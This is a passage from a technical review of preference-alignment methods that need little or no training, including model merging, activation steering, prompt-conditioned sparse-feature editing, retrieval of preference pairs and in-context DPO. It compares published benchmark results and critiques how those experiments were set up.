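| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 15.6 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 45.5 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 50.3 |

Setting λ to 2 helped three of the four models considerably but not the smallest. It can also have side effects that don't show up on a single-turn benchmark. With the added layer, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.5 at λ = 0.5 to 5.6 at λ = 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the training pairs, which contain only single-turn conversations. That may not be the whole explanation, because combining two full models at λ = 2 gave a second-turn score of 8.3 with the same pairs.

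Their results also show that λ = 2 is not always equivalent to halving β. For the larger Qwen model, they reran DPO with β reduced from 0.01 to 0.005, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 45.5 to 46.7. According to the formula, λ = 2 should have had the same effect, but it raised the score to 58.0. This is probably because the formula assumes training has reached its optimum, while DPO runs usually stop well before that. Setting λ = 2 directly doubles the change in the model's log-odds, but halving β in a short run does not. With DPO, λ is therefore a separate setting to tune and does not reliably predict what retraining would do.

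*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) also uses a DPO model together with its reference model. The method excludes tokens that the DPO model considers unlikely, then picks the one with the highest ratio of DPO probability to reference probability. Without that exclusion, the rule would amount to making λ very large, which tends to produce incoherent text.

### Counting the training runs

None of these methods starts from nothing. The table counts the training they need for data split into K parts.

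| Method | Runs before trying any weights | Runs for each new set of weights | Models run for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO | None | One full run | 1 |
| Merging | K, one per part | None | 1 |
| Merging to choose a mixture, then training on it | K, one per part | None during the search, then one full run | 1 |
| Decoding-time realignment | One full run | None | 2 |
| Combining the predictions of K models | K, one per part | None | K + 1 |

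Training K models on separate parts of the data can take about as much computation as training one model on all of it. If each model makes a single pass over its own part, the K runs together process every pair once, as one pooled run would. Tuning adds more runs. Yang and colleagues considered four values of β and two learning rates, so a full search over five parts would take 40 runs, although a pooled run needs tuning too. Merging saves computation when the developer wants to compare at least two sets of weights or expects to change them later. If the models already exist, even the first comparison needs no training.

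The developer should plan one more training run, on an even mixture of the parts that conflict most, and compare the resulting model with the merged model at the same proportions. Merging errors are likely to be large for this mixture, so if the two models score about the same on each subject, merges at other proportions are probably reliable too. If the merged model is clearly worse on one subject, shorter training runs may bring the two closer. If they don't, the merges can still help rule out poor mixtures, but the final model needs its own training run.

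## Steering a frozen model with averaged preference pairs

Unlike merging, steering can lower the weight of a single doubtful pair, and it takes no gradient steps. The developer runs the existing pairs through the frozen model once, records the difference between the model's activations on the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, and averages those differences into a single vector. Adding that vector to the model's activations as it generates text should make its answers more like the chosen ones. To reweight the pairs, the developer only has to recompute the average from the recorded differences.

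### From activations to a weighted vector

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer reads a list of numbers for every token, adds its own contribution and passes the list on. These numbers are the token's activations, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 keeps 4,096 of them per token. Many researchers suspect that properties of text such as sentiment or refusal correspond to directions in this space. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to exploit such a direction, which is to add a scaled steering vector v to the activations h at one layer:

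h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The common estimate of v is a difference in means, the average activation over texts that have the wanted property minus the average over texts that lack it. Preference pairs supply both kinds of text. According to *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier method called contrastive activation addition averages the differences over hundreds of pairs. With pair weights, the average becomes

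v(w) = Σ_i w_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / Σ_i w_i

where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the activations for the chosen and rejected answers of pair i, at a fixed layer and token position.

The differences don't depend on the pairs' weights, so the developer can store them. With 60,000 pairs and 4,096 16-bit numbers per difference, they take up about half a gigabyte for each layer and position. Computing the vector for a new set of weights then takes well under a second. A weight of 0 removes a pair, and a weight of −1 has the same effect on the sum as flipping the pair's label.

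Reweighting the preference pairs gives the new steering vector exactly, whereas an influence function only estimates the result of new weights and requires approximating a Hessian. The effect of the weights also can't fade, as it can over a long training run, because the model isn't trained any further. But the formula for the vector doesn't cover how the later layers transform the shift, so the developer still has to measure how the answers change.

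### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model had only two activations, one that rises with careful reasoning and one that rises with length. Three preference pairs give these differences between the chosen and the rejected answer:

| Pair | Reasoning | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −1 |

With equal weights the steering vector is (2, 1.33), which pushes the model towards both better reasoning and longer answers. Raising the weight of pair C to 5 gives (1 + 2 + 15, 3 + 2 − 5)/7 = (2.57, 0), and the push towards length disappears. At α = 0.5, an activation of (4, 1) moves to (5, 1.67) with the first vector and to (5.29, 1) with the second.

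The correction works only because pair C has a shorter chosen answer. Reweighting cannot add a contrast that is missing from the pairs, which is also true of weighted training.

If each label from the 100 raters in the first section contributes a difference δ when it favors the long answer and −δ when it favors the short one, equal weights give an average of (60 − 40)δ/100 = 0.2δ. Weighting the 40 labels for the short answer by 3 changes the average to (60 − 120)δ/180 = −0.33δ. The direction reverses at a weight of 1.5, as the reward gap did. The average vector is also longer when raters agree more, and a 99 to 1 split with equal weights would give 0.98δ. Some methods rescale every vector to a standard length, so a narrow majority steers the model as strongly as a near-unanimous one.

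### One gradient step

Steering and preference training are related by a short calculation. Take answers that are one token long. The model scores each possible token by multiplying its final activations h with a fixed list of numbers u for that token, then turns the scores into probabilities. The scaling factor is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the difference:

log P(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x) = h · (u⁺ − u⁻)

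*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) considers a simple preference loss, the negative average of this difference over all pairs. Its gradient with respect to the activations is the negative average of u⁺ − u⁻, whatever the current activations are. One gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes h to h + η · average(u⁺ − u⁻), which is steering with strength η. The same argument applies to earlier layers, with the direction backpropagated through the network. Weighting the pairs would make the average a weighted one.

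DPO's built-in weighting is equal for all pairs at the start, so the first DPO step points in the same direction as a step on the simple loss.

The argument takes a shortcut by treating activations as the things that training adjusts. Real training adjusts parameters, and the same parameter change moves the activations of different prompts by different amounts. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, include this effect. After one small step on N examples, the activations for a new prompt x change by approximately

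Δh(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ_i κ(x, x_i) ∇_h ℓ_i

where κ measures how strongly a parameter change made for example i also affects prompt x. If κ is 1 everywhere, every prompt gets the same shift. The difference in means then follows from one particular loss, −‖h⁺ − h⁻‖², which rewards the model for moving the activations of the two answers apart. That loss contains no answer probabilities and has no minimum. So averaging activation differences does correspond to a gradient step, but on an objective other than DPO's.

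A full DPO run departs further from a single shift because each pair's influence on training shrinks as its margin grows, whereas a steering vector is fixed in advance. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) add in *MetaSteer* that the formula above holds for a longer answer only at the token where the chosen and rejected texts first differ. The direction u⁺ − u⁻ also depends on which two tokens a pair contrasts, so using a single direction for all pairs is a local approximation. When they trained small adapters with DPO, the resulting shifts varied with the context, and the shifts for some concepts stayed much closer to a fixed direction than those for others.

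Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve a model's other abilities better than steering does. Training takes many small steps and can balance several behaviours, while steering takes one large step in one direction and disturbs unrelated abilities more or less at random. Under their assumptions, the wanted behaviour at first improves in proportion to the steering strength, but the probability of answering unrelated questions correctly falls in proportion to its square. If a strength of 1 improved the behaviour by 10 points and lowered that probability by 1 point, a strength of 3 would improve the behaviour by 30 points and lower the probability by 9. Their measurements on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 followed this pattern. A modest strength is therefore often worthwhile, but doubling it may not be.

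### PaLRS and one hundred pairs

*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) compares plain averaging with DPO. Its method, PaLRS, draws 100 random pairs from a mathematics or coding dataset. It feeds the answers to the model without their questions and records the activations at the last few tokens of the chat template, where the model would begin its reply. Each combination of a middle or later layer and one of these token positions yields a candidate vector. PaLRS picks one, rescales it to the length of the average activation for chosen answers, and adds it at that layer for every token.

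They tried this on five models. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and HumanEval of short programming tasks. The scores are percentages.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K, mathematics vector | HumanEval before | HumanEval, coding vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 34 | 41 | 38 | 48 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 62 | 70 | 60 | 67 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 72 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Mistral, 7B | 45 | 53 | 15 | 23 |
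| OLMo 2, 7B | 75 | 77 | 52 | 60 |

La Cava and Tagarelli report average relative gains of about 14% on GSM8K and 22% on HumanEval. The average gain is 7 percentage points on both tests, and the relative gain is larger on HumanEval mainly because Mistral started from 15% on that test.

They measured these scores on shortened benchmarks, which estimate a model's score on the full test with an average error of up to 2%, and they treat any consistent gain above that as real. But because that error is an average, a single score can be off by more. On a test of 100 randomly sampled questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Selecting the questions carefully should reduce that, but probably not enough to show whether OLMo's 2-point gain is real.

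How La Cava and Tagarelli chose their settings is a bigger concern. They give a formula for picking the layer and position, but their appendix lists both as the best results of a grid search, along with the strength and the random seed that determined which 100 pairs to use. They recommend tuning the strength on held-out data but describe no such data in their own set-up. Reporting the best of several draws of pairs raises the score even if all draws are equally good. For example, if scores varied between draws with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten would average 4.6 points above a typical one.

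The best steering strength ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the model and task. A strength of 1.0 over-steered every model, and Mistral and the smallest Llama began to deteriorate at about 0.4 to 0.6.

Steering made some models worse at other tasks, especially the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Its mathematics vector lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 78% to 73%, and its HumanEval score from 60% to 56%. Its coding vector lowered its GSM8K score from 62% to 57%. For the other four models, scores on five general tests changed by less than 1% on average. OLMo's coding vector raised its GSM8K score to 78%, slightly more than its mathematics vector did. The vectors may therefore carry something more general than skill in one subject, such as a tendency to work step by step.

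PaLRS took about 25 seconds to produce one vector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, against 2,444 seconds for DPO, but a grid search also has to test every setting. PaLRS scored higher than DPO on GSM8K for all five models, though the DPO runs look weak. The longest lasted only about 39 steps (10,000 pairs in batches of 256), and the learning rate was still rising for the first 20. The margins La Cava and Tagarelli report imply that DPO barely changed the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score and lowered Mistral's. PaLRS might not outscore a well-tuned DPO run.

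### DSPA and shifts that depend on the prompt

A fixed vector pushes every answer in the same direction, even when people want different kinds of answers to different prompts. Suppose clarifying questions make up 30% of the tokens in good medical answers and 10% in bad ones, but 5% in good coding answers and 25% in bad ones. If the dataset has equal numbers of medical and coding pairs, the average difference is zero, so the fixed vector captures neither preference.

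Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, keep such cases apart. They use sparse autoencoders to split the model's internal state into separate features at two layers. An early layer supplies features of the prompt and a late one supplies features of the answer. From the preference pairs they build a table with one row per prompt feature i and one column per answer feature j:

A_ij = (1/N) Σ_k g_i(x_k) · [ ρ_j(y_k⁺) − ρ_j(y_k⁻) ]

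Here g_i(x_k) is 1 if feature i is unusually active in prompt k and 0 otherwise, and ρ_j is the share of an answer's tokens on which feature j is active. For a new prompt, DSPA finds the 32 most active prompt features, adds up their rows and picks the 16 answer features with the lowest totals, which are most typical of rejected answers. While the model writes, DSPA reduces those features on any token where they are active. In the example, it would suppress clarifying questions for coding prompts but not for medical ones.

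The table below shows results with all 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and with only 250. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and AlpacaEval scores are win rates in per cent. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge. All the models had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's conversation data.

| Model and method | MT-Bench, all pairs | MT-Bench, 250 pairs | AlpacaEval, all pairs | AlpacaEval, 250 pairs |
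|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 3.91 | – | 17.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, DPO | 4.36 | 3.91 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, DSPA | 4.39 | 3.95 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | 4.39 | – | 21.1 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO | 5.05 | 4.10 | 17.4 | 16.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DSPA | 5.02 | 4.82 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, unsteered | 4.12 | – | 13.5 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 5.52 | 4.34 | 24.6 | 16.8 |
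| Qwen3-8B, DSPA | 4.86 | 4.69 | 17.8 | 18.2 |

With all the pairs, DSPA scores about the same as DPO on MT-Bench for the two Gemma models and well below it for Qwen. With 250 pairs, DSPA scores higher than DPO on both of the larger models, because DPO needs many examples to learn from and the average DSPA uses stabilizes with relatively few.

The AlpacaEval results are less favourable to steering than they first appear. With all the pairs, DSPA beat DPO on both Gemma models. On the larger one, however, it scored below the unsteered model, and a simple instruction placed before the prompt beat both, at 22.5%. DPO lowered the AlpacaEval score of both Gemma models, which suggests a poor choice of settings. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned DPO only lightly and more tuning might improve it. Their learning rate was ten times the one La Cava and Tagarelli used for their largest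 DPO runs.

Conditioning on the prompt seems to help. A fixed shift estimated from the same pairs almost matched DSPA on the smallest model (4.32 on MT-Bench) but did not improve on the unsteered version of the larger Gemma. Editing the same set of sparse features for every prompt made all three models worse.

Building the table for Qwen took about 48 minutes on one graphics processor, while DPO took nearly 12 hours on four. DSPA also needs a pair of sparse autoencoders trained for each model. Wedgwood and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on preference data. In a cheaper version of the MT-Bench test, replacing these with the public autoencoders made no difference on average for the smaller Gemma but lowered the larger Gemma's score from 3.48 to 3.04.

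### What the averages contain

Because DSPA works with separate features, Wedgwood and colleagues could examine what it changes. They had a language model categorize the 50 answer features most associated with chosen answers and the 50 most associated with rejected ones. Of these 100, 62% concerned discourse, such as filler phrases, polite openings and requests for clarification, and 12% concerned subject matter. In a random sample of 50 features, the shares were 30% and 36%. The contrast is large, although nobody checked the categories by hand.

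Averaging makes this outcome likely because a polite opening can distinguish good answers from bad on thousands of prompts, while a fact about drug doses matters for only a few and nearly disappears from the average. This helps explain why 250 pairs are almost enough. It also suggests that steering works better for preferences about style than about content, though DSPA's MT-Bench gains on the larger Gemma model extended to math and coding questions.

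*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) found that steering had little effect on a substantive preference. The study tried to reduce the weight three models gave to a value, such as security or achievement, and then had them judge everyday conflicts described on Reddit. The steering vectors were built from pairs of statements that affirmed or opposed the value. Steering shifted the models' judgments in the expected direction by an average of −0.8 to 1.2 percentage points on the paper's measure, compared with −3.6 to 1.1 for DPO on the same pairs and 5 to 18.5 for supervised fine-tuning on numerical survey ratings. Since DPO failed too, the problem may be the pairs, which contrast general statements about a value rather than judgments of particular cases.

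### Unequal weights remain untested

PaLRS and DSPA both give every pair in the average the same weight. Their results are evidence that developers can use preference pairs without a training run, but they are not evidence that reweighting the pairs improves a model. No published study appears to have compared equal and unequal pair weights in a steering vector.

The seed search in PaLRS comes closest to such a test. Each seed selects 100 pairs from a larger dataset, which is the same as giving every other pair a weight of zero, so trying several seeds amounts to trying several sets of weights. But La Cava and Tagarelli report only the best seed for each model and task. Without the other seeds' scores, readers can't tell whether the best seed did well because its pairs were better or by chance.

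In Sharma and Trivedi's formula, κ can also give more weight to examples that resemble the current prompt. These weights depend on the prompt, not on a pair's quality or who supplied it. In their main experiments, they set κ to 1 for every example and found that this worked surprisingly well.

One result from DSPA suggests that the choice of pairs may matter little for general quality. Wedgwood and colleagues rebuilt the table using 1,000 pairs from two other datasets, PRISM and the Chatbot Arena votes. In their cheaper MT-Bench test, the smaller Gemma scored 2.90 with PRISM and 2.85 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 2.97 originally. The larger one scored 3.55 and 3.43, compared with 3.48. If replacing the whole dataset changes the score by no more than 0.12, moderate weights within one dataset will probably change it less. Weights might still matter for a narrower goal, such as removing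 the push towards length in the example above.

Prompt conditioning also makes subject weights partly redundant. Tripling the weight of every medical pair would triple the medical row of DSPA's table, apart from a scaling factor common to all rows. The ranking of answer features would therefore stay the same for a prompt that activates only the medical feature. Weights that distinguish careful from careless medical labels could still change that ranking.

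Unequal weights make the vector noisier. The effective sample size is only a rough guide for neural networks, but it works well for a steering vector because the vector is an average. Each extra pair takes only two passes through the model, so a developer who plans to reweight should store differences for the whole dataset rather than for only 100 pairs.

Before testing any answers, the developer can check whether the weights change the vector enough to matter. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine between the equal and reweighted vectors is 0.83. The developer can also compute equally weighted vectors from random halves of the data. If those differ from one another as much as the reweighted vector differs from the original, the new weights have changed the vector no more than a different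 sample would. If the reweighted vector differs by more than that, the developer should retune its strength, because a strength that suited the old direction may be too much for the new one.

### Learning the shift instead of averaging it

Several methods keep the language model frozen but learn the steering vector by gradient steps. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* uses a preference optimisation method called BiPO and argues that the resulting vector is more precise than one made by averaging. *YaPO* (2026) learns the vector in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder and trains only that vector.

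In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) find where a shift would matter by switching off one component of the model at a time, such as an attention head, and measuring how much this strengthens or weakens the preferred behaviour. They then add small controllers at a few of the most influential places. Each controller is either a fixed vector or a simple function of the current activations, and together they have between 256 and 16,384 parameters. The controllers are trained on preference pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's. The language model's own parameters don't change, but the method still needs a training run.

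The table gives results for two tasks, in per cent. In ConFiQA, the model must answer from a supplied passage that contradicts what it learned earlier. The first column is the share of answers that contain the right response, and the second is the share that contain only the right response. The last column is the win rate of GPT-J's summaries against human-written ones.

| Method | ConFiQA, contains the answer | ConFiQA, exact answer | Summaries |
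|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 59.4 | 3.7 | 44.4 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 44.0 | 62.1 |
| BiPO | 82.0 | 70.8 | 51.9 |
| Controllers active on the prompt only | 82.5 | 64.7 | 52.8 |
| Controllers active throughout | 81.9 | 0.0 | 61.7 |

The controllers come close to DPO on summaries only if they stay active while the model writes. On ConFiQA, the same setting produces no exact answers, because the correct answer appears in 82% of outputs but always with other text. Zhang and colleagues used DPO models that others had released, so the comparison with DPO doesn't control for training data or computation. Adding controllers to a DPO model raised the summary score further, to 68.6%, which suggests that the two methods can complement each other.

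Changing the pair weights would require retraining the controllers. This updates very few parameters, but every pair must still pass forwards and backwards through the full model. Having so few parameters might also help reweighting. A few hundred parameters shared by thousands of pairs cannot fit each pair separately, so the weights should keep influencing the result even in a long training run.

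## Placing selected preference pairs in the prompt

Steering requires access to a model's activations and averages thousands of pairs into one direction. A developer without that access can put a few pairs into the prompt as text. Language models can often learn a task from examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, and the examples affect only the answer to that prompt.

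A prompt has room for only a few pairs, and developers usually choose them by embedding distance. An embedding model turns each stored text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. When a question arrives, the system embeds it, measures its distance from every stored text and copies the k nearest into the prompt. Developers already use this technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to supply models with facts.

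### Weights that change with every question

Retrieval amounts to a pair weight that depends on the question x:

w_i(x) = 1 if pair i is among the k nearest to x, and 0 otherwise

The earlier dataset has 900 general pairs and 100 medical ones. If half of the users' questions are about medicine and the embeddings separate the subjects well, medical questions retrieve medical pairs and general questions retrieve general ones, so half of the retrieved pairs are medical. The developer doesn't have to estimate that share, whereas weighted training needed a weight of 9 on each medical pair to reach the same balance. But with k = 4, the effective sample size for each answer is 4, compared with 360 for the weighted run, so one carelessly labeled pair makes up a quarter of the evidence.

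Giving a preference pair a weight of 3 in a loss triples its contribution, but printing it three times in a prompt isn't guaranteed to triple its effect. *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from earlier tokens. There, the examples add a separate term to each layer's output, as if they had temporarily changed its parameters, and three copies would triple that term. Real attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens, so two more copies of an example would raise its share from 50% to 75%, or from 90% to only 96%.

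The order and wording of the examples in the prompt also matter, whereas the terms of a loss can be added in any order. Five examples can be arranged in 120 ways. Song and colleagues treat the order as crucial and let their retriever set it, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) cites a 2022 paper about example order.

Even the labels showing which answer was preferred may have little effect. In a training loss, swapping a pair's chosen and rejected answers reverses its effect. Wang and colleagues made the same swap in the prompts of personalised reward models, which read a user's past comparisons before scoring new answers, and only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed. The models were using the examples, since adding them raised training accuracy on one dataset from about 49% to at least 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as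 the topics a user had asked about, and simple changes to the prompt did not help. Models that write answers may behave differently, but a developer can run the same test by swapping the labels in the prompts for a few dozen questions. If the answers barely change, the model is using the content of the examples but not the preferences they record.

### RAG-Pref

*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) proposes RAG-Pref. The developer first builds one database of chosen answers and another of rejected answers. For each question, the system finds the k nearest texts in each database. It adds both groups to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, and tells the model to follow the chosen answers and avoid the rejected ones. The model then generates its answer as usual.

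The two searches are independent, so the retrieved chosen and rejected answers may come from different pairs. The prompt might then place a good answer about one subject beside a bad answer about another, leaving it unclear which difference matters. An earlier paper on the method, *MCP Safety Training* (2025), also split the stored texts into short chunks, so the prompt could contain fragments.

Halloran tested RAG-Pref on versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using preference pairs from UltraFeedback. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the others also had preference training with DPO, SimPO, or a reinforcement learning method (PPO or RTO). The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected win rates in per cent.

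| Training | AlpacaEval 2, no retrieval | Chosen answers only | RAG-Pref | MT-Bench, no retrieval | Chosen answers only | RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 14.2 | 13.3 | 14.5 | 5.74 | 5.97 | 6.01 |
| DPO | 14.5 | 21.8 | 24.8 | 6.00 | 6.12 | 6.19 |
| PPO | 18.3 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 6.22 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| SimPO | 16.9 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 5.84 | 5.74 | 5.84 |
| RTO | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.5 | 6.54 | 6.75 | 6.83 |

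As a substitute for DPO training, RAG-Pref gives the supervised model nearly the same scores (14.5 and 6.01) as the DPO model gets without retrieval (14.5 and 6.00). However, DPO had hardly improved the supervised model on AlpacaEval. Without the length correction, the DPO model leads by 12.9% to 10.9%.

The large gains come from adding retrieval to models that already had preference training. The DPO model's score rose by 10.4 points, even though it had trained on the same pairs. Chosen answers alone provided 7.4 of those points. Since stronger models wrote many of the UltraFeedback answers, some of the gain may come from good material on a similar question rather than from a learned preference.

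With 4,410 pairs and a 14-billion-parameter model, building the databases took about six seconds, while DPO took 13.3 hours. Answering the test requests then took 1.8 hours instead of 1.4, and memory use rose from 1.3 to 1.7 gigabytes per instance. Because every answer takes extra time, the total time saved shrinks as the number of requests grows.

Halloran also compared RAG-Pref with OPAD, a method that Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*. OPAD uses a written principle instead of preference pairs. At each token, it compares the model's probabilities with and without the principle and exaggerates the difference. Zhu and colleagues found that OPAD took about twice the normal generation time, used no extra memory and beat prompting with five examples in most of their tests. In Halloran's tests, however, it took nearly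 four times as long as ordinary generation, used over five times the memory and cut the supervised model's AlpacaEval score from 14.2% to 2.3%. OPAD probably depends heavily on its settings, so RAG-Pref's lead in these tests is weak evidence that it is the better method.

### Refusing harmful tool requests

Halloran developed RAG-Pref for the narrower problem that language models with access to tools often carry out a harmful request if it sounds friendly and contains none of the usual warning signs. The models connect to tools, such as programs that read and edit files, through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Halloran built pairs in which the chosen answer refuses such a request and the rejected answer carries it out, and added pairs for harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of refusals, averaged over ten answers to each of 115 harmful requests.

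| Model | Original | DPO | RAG-Pref | DPO and RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 32 | 45 | 63 | 74 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 15 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35 | 43 | 95 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 14 | 15 | 59 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 14B | 16 | 18 | 64 | 68 |

RAG-Pref did better than DPO on every model except the smallest, which also gained the most from combining the two methods. Halloran describes the retrieved pairs as a reminder of what the model learned in training.

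Average refusal rates make the models look safer than they are, because one harmful action may be enough to do damage. *MCP Safety Training* therefore also reports the share of requests that a model refuses in all ten answers. This share was 19% for the Qwen model with RAG-Pref, compared with an average refusal rate of 64%, and 80% for Llama 3.1 with both methods, compared with an average of 97%.

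The same paper reports that the models still accepted nearly all harmless requests. This result is less reassuring because the refusal detector was chosen partly for labeling answers to those same requests as acceptances. The comparison with ordinary RAG is also uneven. RAG-Pref improved refusal in all ten answers about elevenfold over ordinary RAG, but ordinary RAG drew only on harmless examples and so never showed the model a refusal.

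### What the theorem proves

Halloran's theorem concerns "contrastive information", the extra information that rejected answers add to a prompt that already contains chosen ones. Write Y for the model's answer, X for the question, and Z⁺ and Z⁻ for the retrieved chosen and rejected texts. The theorem states that

I(Y; Z⁻ | X, Z⁺) > 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof assumes that chosen and rejected texts come from different distributions and that the model responds to what is in its prompt. The second assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion.

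A positive value means that the rejected texts change the probabilities of the model's answers, but not necessarily for the better. A model that ignored the instruction and copied the rejected answers would also satisfy the theorem. Lower uncertainty doesn't guarantee better answers either, because a model can become more certain of a bad answer.

Halloran also estimated that rejected answers accounted for between 0.07% and 0.68% of the total shift in the model's probabilities on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Halloran attributes these small values to UltraFeedback, where the two answers in a pair are often similar. The case for including rejected answers therefore depends on the benchmark scores.

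### In-Context DPO

Song and colleagues, whose paper first appeared online in 2024, use examples both to generate answers and to choose among them. The score follows DPO's implicit reward, but in place of the trained model it uses the untrained model with examples d in its prompt:

S(x, y) = log π(y | d, x) − log π(y | x)

Suppose answer A has a log-probability of −40 with the examples and −50 without them, while answer B has −35 and −38. B is more probable in both cases, but A scores 10 and B scores 3, so the method returns A. The subtraction keeps an answer from scoring well just because the model was already likely to write it. Song and colleagues assume that adding examples has the same effect as ideal preference training. Under that assumption, the score matches the DPO reward, up to scale and a constant for each question.

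By default, the method puts two examples in the prompt, generates three answers and returns the one with the highest score. An extended version selects examples first by matching words near the end of the conversation and then by embedding distance. It also replaces π(y | x) with the probability the model assigns to y when its prompt contains rejected answers and an instruction to be offensive and unhelpful, which widens the contrast.

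The table shows average scores from a separate reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Higher scores are better. The three models have about 7 billion parameters each, and the fine-tuned versions were trained with LoRA.

| Method | LLaMA | LLaMA 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −36.5 | −30.7 | −11.8 |
| Examples, no scoring | 18.1 | 57.0 | 63.7 |
| In-Context DPO | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
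| In-Context DPO, extended | 51.6 | 69.7 | 73.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.7 | 57.6 | 63.4 |
| DPO | 43.0 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| In-Context DPO, answers from the original dataset | −20.0 | −16.1 | −12.4 |

The basic method scored below DPO on all three models, and the extended method scored above it. Most of the improvement over the untuned model comes from the examples, and scoring adds 5 to 7 points.

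In the main experiments, the example answers came from LLaMA2-chat, which had already been through preference training. When Song and colleagues used the dataset's own answers instead (last row), scores fell sharply, and Mistral did slightly worse than with no examples. A few answers from a well-aligned model can apparently provide much of the benefit of fine-tuning, but a developer who takes examples from existing preference pairs may not get that benefit.

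Better answers don't always make better examples. GPT-3.5's answers scored higher than LLaMA2-chat's, but using them as examples lowered LLaMA 2's result from 62.3 to 53.9. Song and colleagues found that LLaMA2-chat's answers were closer to what the three models would write. Weighted training has a similar problem with answers from other models.

### Adding more examples

Fine-tuning usually improves with more data, so in-context learning can replace it only if it also improves with more examples. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct comparison in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, though they used single good answers instead of preference pairs. They gave two untuned models the same examples, either in the prompt or as training data.

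With Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning gave nearly the same MT-Bench scores for first answers when using up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, only fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama 3.1, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. Prompting levelled off at 10 to 30 examples on both models, although Llama's prompt had room for more than 200.

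The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was larger on follow-up questions. Adding more single-turn examples to the prompt lowered the models' scores on the second turn of a conversation, eventually below their scores with no examples. Fine-tuning on the same data raised second-turn scores. Two-turn examples in the prompt helped, raising Llama 3.1's second-turn score from 5.3 to 6.4.

Zhao and colleagues also re-examined URIAL, a three-example prompt. URIAL raised Llama 3.1's overall score from 5.7 to 6.1, while the official fine-tuned version scored 8.0. Part of URIAL's earlier success came from its settings for picking tokens. With those settings, Mistral scored 6.6 on first answers without examples and 7.0 with URIAL.

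Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, put an instruction derived from preference pairs in the prompt, instead of the pairs themselves. One language model reads 20 pairs and proposes rules that explain the choices. The system removes duplicates, tests the rules on other pairs, and has a model turn the best ones into the instruction. Averaged over seven datasets, answers generated with this instruction won about 70% of comparisons against those of a DPO model trained on roughly 1,000 pairs.

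Adding more pairs did not steadily raise the win rate. In a separate series with another judge, the average win rate was 64% with 10 pairs, 65% with 20 and 62% with 50. On one dataset it fell from 93% with 20 pairs to 27% with 30, then rose to 75% with 40. Results also depended on the judge, and on Anthropic's helpfulness data the same set-up had a win rate of 58% with one judge and 29% with the other. Krishnan and colleagues say the instruction barely captured the preferences in that dataset, which come from many kinds of request and don't reduce to a few rules. They don't recommend the method as a replacement for preference training when thousands of labels are available.

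Their experiments include a rare test of how to choose pairs. With randomly selected pairs, the system won 70% of comparisons with DPO. It won 52% with the pairs that had the best chosen answers and 58% with those that had the largest quality gap. When the system wrote the rules as a numbered list instead of a paragraph, pairs with a small gap did best, at 58%, and random selection fell to 47%. The best way to choose pairs changed with the format of the prompt, so these results give little support to any fixed set of weights.

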